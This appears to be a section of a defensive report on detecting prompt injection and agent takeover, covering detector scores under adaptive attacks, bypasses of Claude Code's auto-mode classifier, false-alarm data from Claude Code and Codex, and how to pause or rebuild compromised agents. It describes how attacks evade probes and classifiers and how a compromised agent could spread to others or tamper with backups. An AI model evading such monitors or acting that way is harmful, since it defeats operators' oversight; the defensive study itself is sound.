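### Tests with yesterday's attacks

Most detection rates are measured on attacks written before the test and without the particular detector in mind. Even switching to another fixed set of attacks can sharply lower a good score. In Liu's study, with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless text, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand inputs of the first benchmark's type. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) set thresholds for three detectors on a clean benchmark and kept them while changing the attacks. The detectors missed most of the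 attacks that worked on live models.

An attacker who studies the defence can evade it even more effectively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that stronger, adaptive attacks get past jailbreak and prompt injection defences that had withstood fixed attacks.

Later work supports this. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, a probe on the model's hidden states separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. But it blocked none of the prompts from an attack adapted to the probe, because the attack had moved their scores into the range of harmless prompts. Their best safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of a second kind that used a thirtieth of the search effort. These were jailbreaks of an old 7-billion-parameter model, so the percentages may not apply to agents, but injection probes work in much the same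 way.

In a more recent case, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The outside testers had optimised the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Separately, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode's action classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting some that Apollo had held back.

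Three weeks later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, described a new attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. Willison later added that it isn't classic prompt injection, because the model never follows an attacker's instructions. Instead, the agent runs harmful code without recognising that it is harmful. The result of zero in 720 may therefore be accurate for the attacks tested but be little guide to how often a different kind of attack would succeed.

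### False alarms in Claude Code and Codex

Very little published data exists on false alarms in real use. The best figures come from two companies' coding agents and cover checks that block dangerous actions whatever their cause, including an agent's own mistakes. Neither company reports how often its checks falsely flag a takeover.

In Claude Code's auto mode, standing rules allow routine actions such as reading files. A fast classifier that errs towards blocking checks the rest, and a slower one rechecks whatever the first flags. Anthropic reports that, on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the slower classifier cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had flagged, which raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts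 to send data out. With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anything from 8% to 30%.

At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but doesn't say how many of the blocks were correct.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that restricts its access to files and the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer path in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved.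 The remaining 0.9% is the closest figure to a false positive rate, although some users approve requests without reading them.

### Matching the response to the alarm rate

The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on the response each one triggers. The table uses the earlier example of a million tool outputs, with assumed times for each response.

| Response | Assumed time per alarm | 10,000 false alarms (1% rate) | 100 false alarms (0.01% rate) |
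|---|---|---|---|
| Second check by a model | 1 second | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| Pause until a person has looked | 5 minutes | 830 hours | 8 hours |
| Rebuild from a clean state | 1 hour | 10,000 hours | 100 hours |

A response is worth making if the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected cost of responding to a false alarm. Write p for the precision, L for the loss prevented and c for that cost:

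p·L > (1 − p)·c

At the 1% false positive rate there are about 105 false alarms for every real one, so L must be more than 105 times c. A one-second check easily meets that condition. A rebuild that takes a day's work meets it only if a takeover would do damage equal to more than 105 days' work.

Both coding agents keep c low by letting the agent continue after a block. Anthropic says a false positive usually leads to one retry, in which the agent tries another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the program ends if nobody is there. Codex likewise stops after repeated denials. This works because the check comes before the action, whereas blocking the next action after a late alarm doesn't undo the one already taken.

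People are a poor second check when nearly every alarm is false. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was clearly dangerous. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells auto mode, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, but the decline within sessions suggests that an operator who sends people fewer alarms will get better decisions about each.

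A pause stops an attacker from using the agent further, but it can also prevent the agent from limiting the damage. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. An automatic pause should therefore cut off the agent's credentials and network access, and leave the operator a separate way to stop anything the agent has already started.

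Rebuilding takes the most resources and can fail if the operator replaces the wrong part. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a new copy of the model won't remove a malicious skill, and that deleting the email that triggered an attack won't remove instructions already in memory. A full rebuild has to cover memory, document stores, start-up files, plugins and configuration as well as the weights. The backups need to be protected by credentials that the agents don't have, since an agent that can alter a backup could damage it or plant the attack in it.

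Other agents can also reinfect a rebuilt agent. In Matsuoka's invented example with two types of agent, the number of affected agents grows by a factor of 1.09 in each round of spread. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can store reduces the factor to 0.38, so the spread dies out. An operator who rebuilds agents one at a time without isolating the rest may have to start again.

After a slow takeover, the operator also has to decide which backup to restore. The alarm may come long after the attacker planted the first entry, in which case a recent backup would restore the attacker's entries too. An older backup is safer but loses more of what the agents have legitimately learned, so it makes sense to look for a second kind of evidence, such as a record of who wrote each memory entry, before choosing.
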